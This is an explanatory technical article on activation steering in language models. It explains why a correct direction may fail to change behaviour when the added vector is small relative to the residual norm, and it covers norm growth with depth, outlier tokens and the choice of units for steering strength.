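# Why a correct direction in a language model can be too weak to change its behavior

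## What it means to add or remove a direction, and why size matters

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the intermediate numbers it computes, without retraining it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, also use it as a test. They find a pattern in those numbers that seems to represent a concept, add or remove it, and see whether the text changes. A change is evidence that the pattern matters, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because the intervention may have been too small.

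*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) describes this problem in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Louapre had a vector for the Eiffel Tower, and the texts that activated it most strongly all referred to the monument. He added a multiple of it at layer 15 and asked the model for ideas for starting a business. At a multiple of 8, the answer had no obvious connection with the tower, apart from a vague leaning toward French food and culture. At 11, the model clearly mentioned the tower. Someone who had stopped at 8 could have concluded that the vector had no effect. The right multiple also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model said it was a large metal structure at 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11.

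### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds to it. The vector's length, called the residual norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here, an activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

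Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

h ← h + attention(N(h))

h ← h + feedforward(N(h))

Here h is the residual stream and N is normalization, a rescaling step that determines how much effect an intervention has. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes h once more and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to h instead of replacing it, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 is still part of the sum at layer 32, unless the layers in between cancel it.

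### Where a direction comes from

A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in this space that researchers take to represent a concept or behavior. The simplest way to get one is to compute a difference of means. The researcher runs two sets of prompts, such as safe and malicious requests, averages each set's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other.

Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the weights, scaled to length 1, serve as the direction. Louapre's vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These dictionary vectors, called features, come without labels, so people infer what each one represents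 from the texts that activate it.

Different methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for positive and negative sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The probe's weights and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This was an easy case because the data were single adjectives from template sentences. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. The best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering it. Steering worked better with directions closer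 to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

A linear probe's direction can differ from the difference between the class means, as a toy example shows. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and true statements average one unit higher than false ones on both. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. A good probe gives the first coordinate little weight because it is noisy evidence, but moving from the average false statement to the average true one means moving equally far along both. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, the best linear probe points about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. A researcher who steers with the probe's weights therefore pushes mostly along the second coordinate, although the classes differ equally on both.

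### Adding and removing

To add a direction, the researcher replaces the activation h during the model's computation with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets how much of it to add. A negative α pushes the other way.

To remove a direction d, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far the activation h extends along the unit direction d. Directional ablation subtracts that much of d from h, leaving no component along d. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction in a model classifying movie reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy.

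Ablation has no coefficient, which makes it look free of the question of size. It isn't. If h·d is 5 at some token, ablation does exactly what adding d with α = −5 would do there. The activation sets the amount, and where h has almost nothing along d, ablation does almost nothing. (It can also do harm of its own, by leaving an activation unlike any the model normally produces.)

### Why relative size counts

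Attention and the feed-forward network never receive h at its full length, because normalization comes first. There are two common versions. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) breaks the older one, LayerNorm, into three steps: remove the part of the vector that is the same in every coordinate, scale the rest to length 1, and multiply by √n, where n is the number of coordinates. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the removal. In practice this makes little difference, since the vectors in trained language models have on average no such uniform part to remove. For RMSNorm the formula is

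N(h) = √n · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the residual norm. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed, learned gain. Doubling h leaves N(h) exactly as it was. What the next layer reads therefore depends on where h points, and an added vector has an immediate effect only so far as it turns h.

The size of the turn follows from a right triangle. Let v be a unit vector at a right angle to h, and write r for the residual norm. The sum h + αv is the long side of a triangle whose short sides are r and α. Its length is √(r² + α²), and it makes an angle θ with the original h, where

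θ = arctan(α / r)

With a residual norm of 100, adding 5 along v turns the activation by about 3 degrees, and adding 50 turns it by about 27 degrees. The last column below gives the component along v after the sum is scaled to length 1 and before the gain is applied.

| Residual norm | α | α / norm | Length of the sum | Angle | Component along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 100.1 | 2.9° | 0.05 |
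| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 111.8 | 26.6° | 0.45 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 11.2 | 26.6° | 0.45 |

An α of 5 is a small change in the first row and a large one in the last. What matters is the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the residual norm at that layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports it alongside α because the scale of the residual stream changes with depth and between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives average norms, at the steered layer, of about 35 for a Llama model and 1,577 for a Qwen model. By the formula, an α of 10 would turn the Llama model's residual vector by 16 degrees and the Qwen model's by less than half a degree.

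Louapre's results are consistent with this. The typical norm at layer 15 was about 15, so his coefficients of 8 and 11 were relative strengths of 0.53 and 0.73, or turns of roughly 28 and 36 degrees. Across 50 prompts, coefficients below 5 (turns of less than about 18 degrees) barely changed the model's behavior. These angles are estimates, and the threshold comes from one feature in one model.

The derivation assumes that v is perpendicular to h, which is a reasonable starting point because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If v instead makes an angle φ with h, then adding it turns h by an angle θ, where tan θ = α sin φ / (r + α cos φ). When v points the same way as h, θ is zero. The addition only makes h longer, and normalization undoes that before the next layer uses it.

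As α grows without limit, the angle in the perpendicular case approaches 90 degrees and the original h vanishes from the next layer's input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the output, that at very large α the logits depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

Ablation also turns h, by an angle of arcsin(|h·d| / r), so removing a component of 5 from an activation of length 100 again turns it by about 3 degrees. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats both interventions as rotations in the plane that contains h and d, with the length of h held constant. Addition can turn h by any angle short of 180 degrees, while ablation always leaves h at a right angle to d.

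Experiments support the view that an activation's direction matters more than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes trained on only the activation's direction did about as well as those trained on the full activation, while those trained on only its length performed near chance. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either turned or rescaled activations in Pythia-410M, a small research model, moving them the same distance each way, and compared the effects on its predictions. Turning raised the prediction error 42.9 times as much as rescaling did at the smallest distance, but only 1.4 times as much at the largest.

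Length still has some influence. In the same experiments, rescaling damaged subject-verb agreement more than turning did, though models with RMSNorm showed a different pattern. Aparin and Gaintseva found that under strong steering, letting the activation grow 20% longer than its original length made the model's predictions of ordinary text markedly better, with little change in the steered behavior. The equations for a layer allow for this, because normalization acts on a copy and the stream itself keeps its full length. A longer h therefore reduces the relative effect of everything that later layers add to it. The angle formula is a good guide to how large an intervention is at the point where it enters, but what the remaining layers do with it has to be measured.

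### Three claims in one failed test

Suppose a researcher adds a vector and the model's behavior doesn't change. The direction may not encode the concept, or it may encode the concept but the model doesn't use it to produce the behavior. It's also possible that the model does use the direction, but the intervention was too small to show it. A single null result isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and each calls for different evidence.

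Evidence that a model encodes information usually comes from a probe, and it can be very strong even if the model doesn't use that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this point to Hewitt and Liang in 2019, and to work by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, who removed the information a probe had found and observed the effect on the model's behavior. The probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a recent case among agents that call software tools, where a probe scored 99% and the model still failed to act.

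One reason a classifier's direction can steer poorly is that training selects for whatever improves classification, whether or not it affects the model's behavior. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to the parts of activation space where changes strongly affect the model. Steering improved substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the information the unrestricted probes used therefore helped with detection but not with steering.

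To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to intervene on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions for capitulation, in which a model flips its answer. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.632, well above chance, but ablating its direction changed nothing. Ablating a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while ablating one that scored 0.778 cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. The paper takes statistical significance to show that a direction carries information, but not that the model acts on it. That seems right, though three directions are too few to establish what score a direction needs before ablating it has an effect. As described above, an ablation that changes nothing is evidence that the model doesn't use the direction only if the activations had a large enough component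 along it for its removal to matter.

Size is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a list of coefficients does not show it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth with a perfect score, but steering at coefficients of 5, 10, 20 and 40 produced no ordered response. Even the largest of these was at most 8.6% of the median residual norm, a turn of about 5 degrees, so the experimenters tested larger doses before drawing their conclusion.

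A sound test of whether a model uses a direction therefore starts by measuring the residual norm at each layer and expressing the intervention's strength in a unit that is comparable across layers. The researcher then chooses a layer and token positions from which the change can reach the output, and raises the coefficient in steps, from values that have no effect to values that break the text. Next, the researcher removes the direction, checking how much there was to remove and whether later layers restore it. Only then can the researcher tell whether the intervention was too weak or the model does not use the direction. An effect that appears only at very large strength needs separate treatment, because the added vector may be overwhelming the information from the prompt.

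## Measure the residual stream before intervening

A researcher chooses the steering coefficient α, but has to measure the residual norm r to convert α into an angle, because r differs between models, between layers of one model and between tokens at one layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids a fixed α because, with this variation, the same value could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

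The measurement only requires running the unmodified model on a calibration set of a few dozen prompts like those in the planned test. The researcher records the norm, or length, of the residual-stream vector for every token at every layer, then computes the mean, median and spread for each layer. A convenient measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Prompt tokens and generated tokens need separate figures, and the prompt figures should also show how the norm varies with position.

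Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements show why these divisions matter. They ran seven models on text from ten sources, including news, code and scientific papers, and computed the coefficient of variation three quarters of the way through each model. The results for four of the models are below.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
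| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

In the Qwen model, the residual stream vector at the last prompt token has about the same length from one prompt to another. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation of the length is nearly five times the mean. Since lengths can't be negative, a few enormous values must be responsible, and most of them are at the start of the prompt. In the models trained to follow instructions, lengths vary much less across generated tokens, which helps because researchers steer those tokens while the model writes. The lengths vary more in the base Llama model, which lacks that training.

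In Gemma models, even the last prompt tokens vary widely in norm. The variation ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, compared with 5% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the extra normalization Gemma applies after each block causes this. A single norm describes Gemma's tokens poorly, and calibration text should closely resemble the test prompts.

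### Why the norm grows with depth

In 2023, researchers measured norm growth in a range of models, focusing on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Excluding the first token, the model's average residual norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or about 4.9 over those 36 layers. An α equal to half the norm at layer 5 is therefore only a tenth of the norm at layer 41, where it turns the activation by about 6 degrees instead of 27.

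The explanation proposed at the time is that each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't include the stream's original length. Without that length, it is hard for a layer to erase an old vector, because it would have to write the exact opposite at the right size. It is easier to write new content slightly larger than the old, which shrinks the old content's share of the total.

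Evidence from GPT-2 XL suggests that the growth is built into the weights. The model's attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as its attention outputs. Its feed-forward networks, given random inputs of a fixed size, also produce steadily larger outputs from layer 30 to layer 43. This helps explain how the norm grows, but the idea that the growth serves to make older content relatively weaker is still a guess.

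Some models don't follow the pattern: the norm grows faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small and falls in some models from the research group EleutherAI. The norm also follows a different curve at the special token that opens a GPT-2 prompt, growing very rapidly at first. This last exception fits the explanation, because nothing comes before the token, so its activations are the same in every prompt and later layers can learn exactly what to cancel.

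The geometry of addition also favors growth. If a layer adds a vector u to the stream h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

The norm rises when u is at a right angle to h or points partly the same way, and falls only if u points far enough against h. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) analyzes the case where each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. After L layers, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its norm is about √L. The next layer would have to add a vector of about that length to overwrite the existing sum.

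With outputs of constant length, this model predicts that the stream grows by a factor of √(41/5), or about 2.9, between layers 5 and 41. In GPT-2 XL it grew by a factor of 4.9, partly because the later layers write longer vectors. Those vectors also seem to point partly along the stream, since the measured outputs were too short to account for the growth if they were perpendicular. A perpendicular output would have to be 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, while an output in the same direction would only have to be 4.5% as long. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream changes abruptly about halfway through the model.

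Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, treat this growth as a harmful side effect of adding vectors. As the stream's norm grows, later layers need larger outputs to change its direction, but training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages larger outputs. They trained small models with a design that controls how far each layer can turn the stream. At 18 layers, the shallowest depth tested, the standard model's norm was about 120 times the redesigned model's. The redesigned models had lower training loss than the standard ones at all five depths, and their advantage grew substantially with depth. Models evidently don't need most of this growth to predict text well, which weakens the case that it is a useful way to forget.

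Newer architectures may not show the usual growth in norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes this growth as well known in pre-normalization models, which normalize only the input to each block, and surveys ways to contain it. These include scaling down what each block reads, normalizing what it writes, and splitting the stream into several parallel ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the stream by the square root of the number of attention and feed-forward blocks that have written to it. If the blocks' outputs were independent and of equal length, this would keep the norm roughly constant. Because RMSNorm's output barely depends on the length of its input, the next block would read almost the same input with or without the division. Two models can therefore do nearly the same computation at very different norms, so an α that works in one may be useless in the other.

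### The same coefficient in three models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the residual norm grows with model size, so a fixed α tends to be a weaker intervention in larger models. But size doesn't reliably predict the norm across model families. Of the three models in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the largest has by far the smallest mean norm at the steered layer. The table adds Gemma to the earlier comparison of the Qwen and Llama models at α = 10, again for a perpendicular activation. The last two columns use a second estimate of the norm.

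| Model and layer | Reported mean norm | Turn at α = 10 | Second estimate of the norm | Turn at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, layer 20 | 1,577 | 0.4° | about 820 | 0.7° |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 772 | 0.7° | about 470 | 1.2° |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 35 | 16° | about 13 | 38° |

The reported means cover all prompt tokens, including the formatting tokens of the chat template. In the Qwen model, the completion tokens had a mean norm of only about 840. The difference matters at the strengths the experiment used, since an α of 1,000 turns the residual stream vector by 32 degrees if its norm is 1,577, but by 50 degrees if it is 840. A researcher who relied on the prompt average would badly underestimate how far the intervention turned the vectors at the completion tokens.

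The prompt average may not describe the prompt well either. Adding a feature's vector at a strength of 1,000 multiplied the norm of Qwen's activations by 1.57, but an average norm of 1,577 predicts a factor of only about 1.18. The paper attributes this to the smaller norms of completion tokens, which can't be the reason because it measured the factor of 1.57 on prompt tokens. More likely, a few prompt tokens with extremely large norms raised the average, while most had norms close to those of the completion tokens.

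The second estimate in the table tests this idea. Adding a random, and so nearly perpendicular, vector of length α should multiply the norm by √(1 + (α/r)²). In the Qwen model, random vectors of length 1,000 multiplied it by 1.58, which gives an r of about 820. The same calculation gives about 470 for Gemma and 13 for Llama. These estimates are rough because they come from averaged ratios, but all three are well below the reported means. Louapre's typical norm of about 15, at layer 15 of the same Llama model, is also much closer to 13 than to the reported mean of 35. A few long tokens could produce the discrepancy. In a 20-token prompt where 19 tokens have a norm of 820, one token with a norm of about 16,000 raises the mean to roughly 1,580.

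### Outlier tokens and coordinates

Some tokens have very long residual stream vectors, and most of that length comes from a few coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a coordinate massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at that layer. In Llama 2 7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. They occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B, massive values occurred only at the first token, while in Mistral 7B they also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

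Massive values appear most reliably at the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item first in the input of seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the items then developed massive values, although the same items rarely did so later in a text. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way whatever the prompt. That transformation moves it toward a particular direction, which an early feed-forward network strongly amplifies. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the resulting values are hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens.

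These values last through most of the model. In Llama 2 7B they appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31 of 32, when a late block adds nearly equal values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B they last from layer 7 to about layer 35 of 36. Nearly every layer that a researcher might steer falls within these ranges. Not every model shows the final drop. In the pre-normalization baseline of *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), the values kept rising toward the output.

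A model can tolerate such lengths because every block rescales its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore describes a large residual magnitude as "close to free" in the forward pass. As a result, the size of the outliers depends heavily on details of design and training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one setting at a time. The largest value was 3,818 in the standard model and 12,275 without weight decay, though the models predicted text about equally well. Normalizing each block's output as well as its input cut the largest value to 520, and a variant based partly on the OLMo models cut it to 92.

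Released models vary just as much. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, while Gemma 3 has values above 65,536, too large for the 16-bit format float16. Gemma 3 also normalizes block outputs, and the excessive values arise in that normalization, so this design doesn't guarantee a small norm. The learned gains that follow normalization can make the vectors large again.

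Outliers also make the mean norm depend on prompt length. In the Llama 2 7B example, a median coordinate of 0.2 suggests a typical norm of about 20, if the 4,096 coordinates roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose the first token has a norm of 2,600 and every other token has a norm of 20. The mean is then 149 for a 20-token prompt and 46 for a 100-token prompt, while the median is 20 for both. An α of 10 would turn the first token by 0.2 degrees and every other token by 27 degrees, but someone using the 20-token prompt's mean would expect 4 degrees.

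The median norm is the better summary when the researcher adds the same vector at many positions and wants to know its effect on a typical token. A few outliers hardly change it, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which tokens count as outliers. It can still mislead if the tokens form two large groups with different norms, such as a long prompt and a long answer, because it may describe only one of them. It also hides the wide spread in Gemma, so the researcher should report the 25th and 75th percentiles too.

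Excluding tokens makes sense when the researcher needs a mean or a standard deviation, or when the intervention skips those tokens anyway. Dropping the first position is enough for Llama 2 13B but not for Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. A size threshold, such as excluding tokens whose norm is more than ten times the layer's median, also catches punctuation and common words with very large norms. If the researcher steers a single position, such as the last prompt token, neither exclusion is necessary, because only the norm at that position matters.

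A researcher should exclude massive values only from the statistics and leave them in the model's activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive values to zero in Llama 2 7B, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values did no harm. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive values barely affected some other models, including Phi-4, but a researcher can't assume in advance that a given model is one of them.

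The length of the mean activation differs from the mean length of the activations. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) scales its vectors to the former. Two perpendicular activations of length 100 have a mean length of 100, but their average vector is only 71 long. Averaging more varied activations usually shortens the result further, though outliers can lengthen it. In the 100-token example, the first token alone contributes a vector of length 26 to the average, which is longer than a typical activation. Researchers can use either quantity as a scale if they state which one they used, but they need the lengths of individual activations to calculate the angle through which each token turns.

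### A measuring procedure

1. Collect about 50 prompts like those in the planned test, with the same chat template and opening token, and let the unmodified model answer them. If norms vary by 8% between prompts, this fixes the mean to within about 1%. With Gemma's 53%, the uncertainty is 7 or 8%, so use more prompts.
2. Use the exact model version that the test will use. At the point where the vector will enter, and at the same point in every other layer, record each token's norm, its position, and whether it belongs to the prompt or the answer. Convert the activations to 32-bit numbers first, because squaring a value of 256 already overflows float16.
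3. Plot the norm against position at the candidate layers and list the tokens more than ten times as long as the median.
4. For each layer, report the median, the quartiles, the mean and the coefficient of variation, separately for prompt and generated tokens. Give the mean and the coefficient of variation with and without the outliers, and state the rule for excluding them.
5. Take r from the tokens that the intervention will change. To check it, add a random vector of known length at those positions and compare the new norm with √(r² + α²). A large mismatch means that r does not describe those tokens.

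## Choose a unit for the steering strength

Every additive intervention can take the form

h ← h + kρd

where d is the unit direction, ρ is a reference length, and k is the number the researcher varies and reports. The added vector has length |k|ρ, and if the steering vector is d itself, α = kρ. The common conventions differ only in their choice of ρ.

| Reference length ρ | What k = 1 adds | Main weakness |
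|---|---|---|
| Length of the raw steering vector | One copy of that vector | Length depends on how the researcher built the vector |
| Mean residual norm at the layer | A vector as long as the average activation | A few very long tokens distort the mean |
| Each token's own residual norm | A vector as long as that token's activation | Outlier tokens turn as far as ordinary ones |
| Natural difference | The average shift between inputs with and without the concept | Depends on the inputs compared |
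| Standard deviation along d | One typical deviation from the average | Depends on the text and tokens sampled |
| A feature's maximum activation | The strongest response on record | Grows with the amount of text |
| Mean residual norm divided by √n | The amount of a random direction that h contains by chance | Tiny at any single layer |

As before, n is the number of coordinates in the residual stream.

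### The length of a raw difference of means

The simplest convention is to multiply a raw difference of means, v, by α. Setting α = 1 then moves the average activation without the behavior to the average activation with it. But the length of v depends on how well the individual examples agree.

Suppose m pairs of prompts give m differences, δ₁ to δₘ, each of length L, and the average cosine similarity between two of them is c. The squared length of their mean is

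‖v‖² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ·δⱼ

The m terms that pair a difference with itself each equal L². The other m(m − 1) terms average cL², so

‖v‖² = L² [c + (1 − c)/m]

With many pairs, the length of v approaches L√c. If c is 0.1, v is about a third as long as a single difference, and if c is 0.5, it is 71% as long. The same α moves the activations more than twice as far in the second case, even though switching the behavior changes them by the same amount in both.

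The vector's length also depends on the number of pairs. With c = 0.1, a vector from 10 pairs has length 0.44L, while one from 250 pairs has length 0.32L. The extra length is noise that more pairs would have averaged out.

The raw length is still informative because it equals the average component of the single differences along v. With c = 0.1, a typical pair moves the activation by 0.32L along the shared direction and by about 0.95L in directions that vary from pair to pair. Steering with v scaled up to length L, to match the single differences, therefore moves the activation about three times as far along the shared direction as a typical pair does.

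*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured this shrinkage in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior, such as whether it would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each pair of inputs differed only in the answer at the end. In the most steerable datasets, differences from single pairs at layer 13 were about twice as long as their mean vector. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. By the formula, these ratios imply that the average cosine between differences from different pairs was about 0.25 in the most steerable datasets and below about 0.06 in the least steerable.

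Braun then added each vector at α = 1 and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the answer that showed the behavior. The preference shifted the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets whose differences agreed better had larger average effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

The raw unit partly accounts for the link between agreement and average effect. Braun measured agreement as the mean cosine between each difference and the steering vector. If the differences all have length L, this mean is exactly ‖v‖/L, the factor by which averaging shortens the vector. Datasets with better agreement therefore received longer vectors at α = 1, which would have increased their effects even if all the directions had been equally good. The share of questions that shifted the wrong way is better evidence that agreement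 is linked to reliability, because a longer vector enlarges each shift without reversing it, as long as the response is roughly proportional to strength. Agreement also predicted this share, so length alone doesn't explain the link.

Better agreement doesn't guarantee better steering, though. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompts, some with an instruction or worked examples of the behavior. These additions made the differences agree more closely, but no kind of prompt produced clearly better steering than the others. Agreement seems more useful for predicting which behaviors will respond to steering than for choosing how to build a vector.

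Raj rescales the vectors for seven behaviors to their average length at each layer. A given α then adds a vector of the same length for every behavior at that layer, but this length can differ between layers.

### Fractions of the residual norm

Another convention discards the raw length and adds a fraction of the layer's mean norm, r̄:

h ← h + k r̄ d

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calculates r̄ from the negative examples, which lack the concept, and uses three values of k for weak, intermediate and strong steering. This unit corrects for the growth of norms with depth, and the researcher has to calculate the added vector only once per layer. The paper still sets the three values separately for each model and layer, so the same fraction does not have the same effect in all of them.

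The main practical risk is a bad estimate of the mean activation norm. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used main coefficient ranges that extended to 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama. These maximums are 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29 times the reported mean norms, but about 1.2, 0.85 and 0.77 times the norms estimated earlier from random vectors. The largest vector added in Qwen was therefore probably longer than a typical activation, though the reported mean makes it look moderate.

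The coefficient can also be misleading when a researcher adds several unit vectors together, because their sum rarely has length 1. In the same experiment, the sum of a set of Qwen feature vectors had length 1.91. A coefficient of 500 on that sum added a vector of length 955, almost as long as a single feature's vector at a coefficient of 1,000. The researcher should therefore normalize the sum itself.

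*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses each token's own norm instead of a layer average:

h ← h + k‖h‖d

If d is perpendicular to h, this turns every token by arctan k, which is 5.7 degrees at k = 0.1 and 45 degrees at k = 1. The experiments varied k from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used the same code for four kinds of steering vector. This makes the comparison fairer because no vector has an advantage from its raw length. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, the paper's new vector beat a plain difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points across three models.

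Per-token and fixed units affect outlier tokens very differently. In the earlier example, where the first token has a norm of 2,600 and the others have a norm of 20, a fixed vector of length 10 barely turns the first token. With k = 0.5, the per-token rule adds a vector of length 1,300 to the first token and turns it by 27 degrees, the same angle as the others. Some models depend on the massive values in such tokens, so such a large addition could cause damage unrelated to the concept.

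The paper avoids this problem by steering only the generated tokens. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models measured earlier, these tokens vary little in norm, so using the layer's mean norm or each token's own norm gives similar interventions. The choice of unit matters more for prompt tokens, and for models such as Gemma or base Llama.

The rule that divides the mean norm by √n is for steering many layers at once. The squared components of an activation h along n perpendicular directions add up to ‖h‖², so its typical component along a random direction is ‖h‖/√n. One unit is therefore about the size of the component that h has along an unrelated direction by chance. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, one unit is 1/64 of the mean norm, enough to turn an activation by 0.9 degrees.

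If a researcher applies this small push at 16 layers and later layers leave it in place, the total can reach 0.25 of the residual norm, or a turn of 14 degrees. The actual total is smaller because the norm grows from layer to layer, so the earlier additions are shorter. At three times the unit, the upper limit is 0.75 of the norm, or 37 degrees.

One person tested this rule on instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, adding a safety direction to the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through each model. All four gave safer answers at one unit per layer and broke down at three. The shared breaking point is some evidence for scaling by the norm. It is little evidence about the √n factor, because that factor is constant within a model and changes slowly with width. A single informal experiment also can't establish that three units is a general limit.

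### Units from the model's own variation

The residual norm shows how far an intervention turns an activation, but not how that compares with changes that occur without intervention. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) therefore uses the natural difference as the unit. Zhou showed frightening and emotionally neutral photographs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and subtracted its average activation on the neutral ones from its average on the frightening ones. Zhou then added the resulting fear vector while the model judged earthquake damage to buildings.

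At layers 22 to 24, the mean residual norms were between 244 and 391, and the fear vectors were between 33 and 59 long, so a full residual norm is about seven natural differences. The residual norm can serve as a unit, because 0.14 of the norm gives the same vector as one natural difference. Zhou rejected it because adding a full norm would take the activation far outside anything in the data, which is a good reason only to avoid k = 1 in that unit.

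Steering by half a natural difference raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. A random vector of the same length had no significant effect. Larger strengths lowered accuracy in the emotion-recognition task that Zhou used for calibration. Accuracy averaged over four classes was 0.611 without steering, 0.339 at one natural difference and 0.368 at two, where guessing would give 0.25. For a sadness vector, none of the tested strengths was usable, not even half a natural difference.

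Adding one natural difference is therefore not automatically safe. Zhou's setup also adds vectors at three successive layers, and if they point the same way, half a difference at each layer can add up to about one and a half by the last. The unit also depends on which classes are compared. Frightening photographs probably differ more from neutral ones than from sad ones, so using another comparison class would change both the direction and its natural length. For some directions, even adding a full natural difference has no visible effect.

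A researcher can instead use the standard deviation, σ, of the component h·d across a sample of activations. This unit shows how unusual the steered component would be. If the components follow a bell curve, adding two standard deviations moves an average component to a value that only about 2% of activations exceed. But the unit doesn't by itself measure how far steering turns the activation, because along a direction where activations barely vary, even ten standard deviations may be a small fraction of the residual norm.

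The discriminability index, d′, converts natural differences into standard deviations. It is the distance between two class means divided by the standard deviation within a class, so at d′ = 4 one natural difference equals four standard deviations. Braun found that steering had larger effects and caused fewer shifts in the wrong direction on datasets with a larger d′ along the steering vector. When the classes overlap heavily, the same addition leaves many activations on the wrong side of the boundary between them.

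A researcher who gives the steering strength in standard deviations has to say which standard deviation they used. If the sample mixes the two classes equally, the gap between the class means adds to the spread. When that gap is four times the standard deviation within each class (d′ = 4), the standard deviation of the mixed sample is 2.2 times the one within each class, so a strength of "two standard deviations" is 2.2 times larger if it is measured on the mixed sample.

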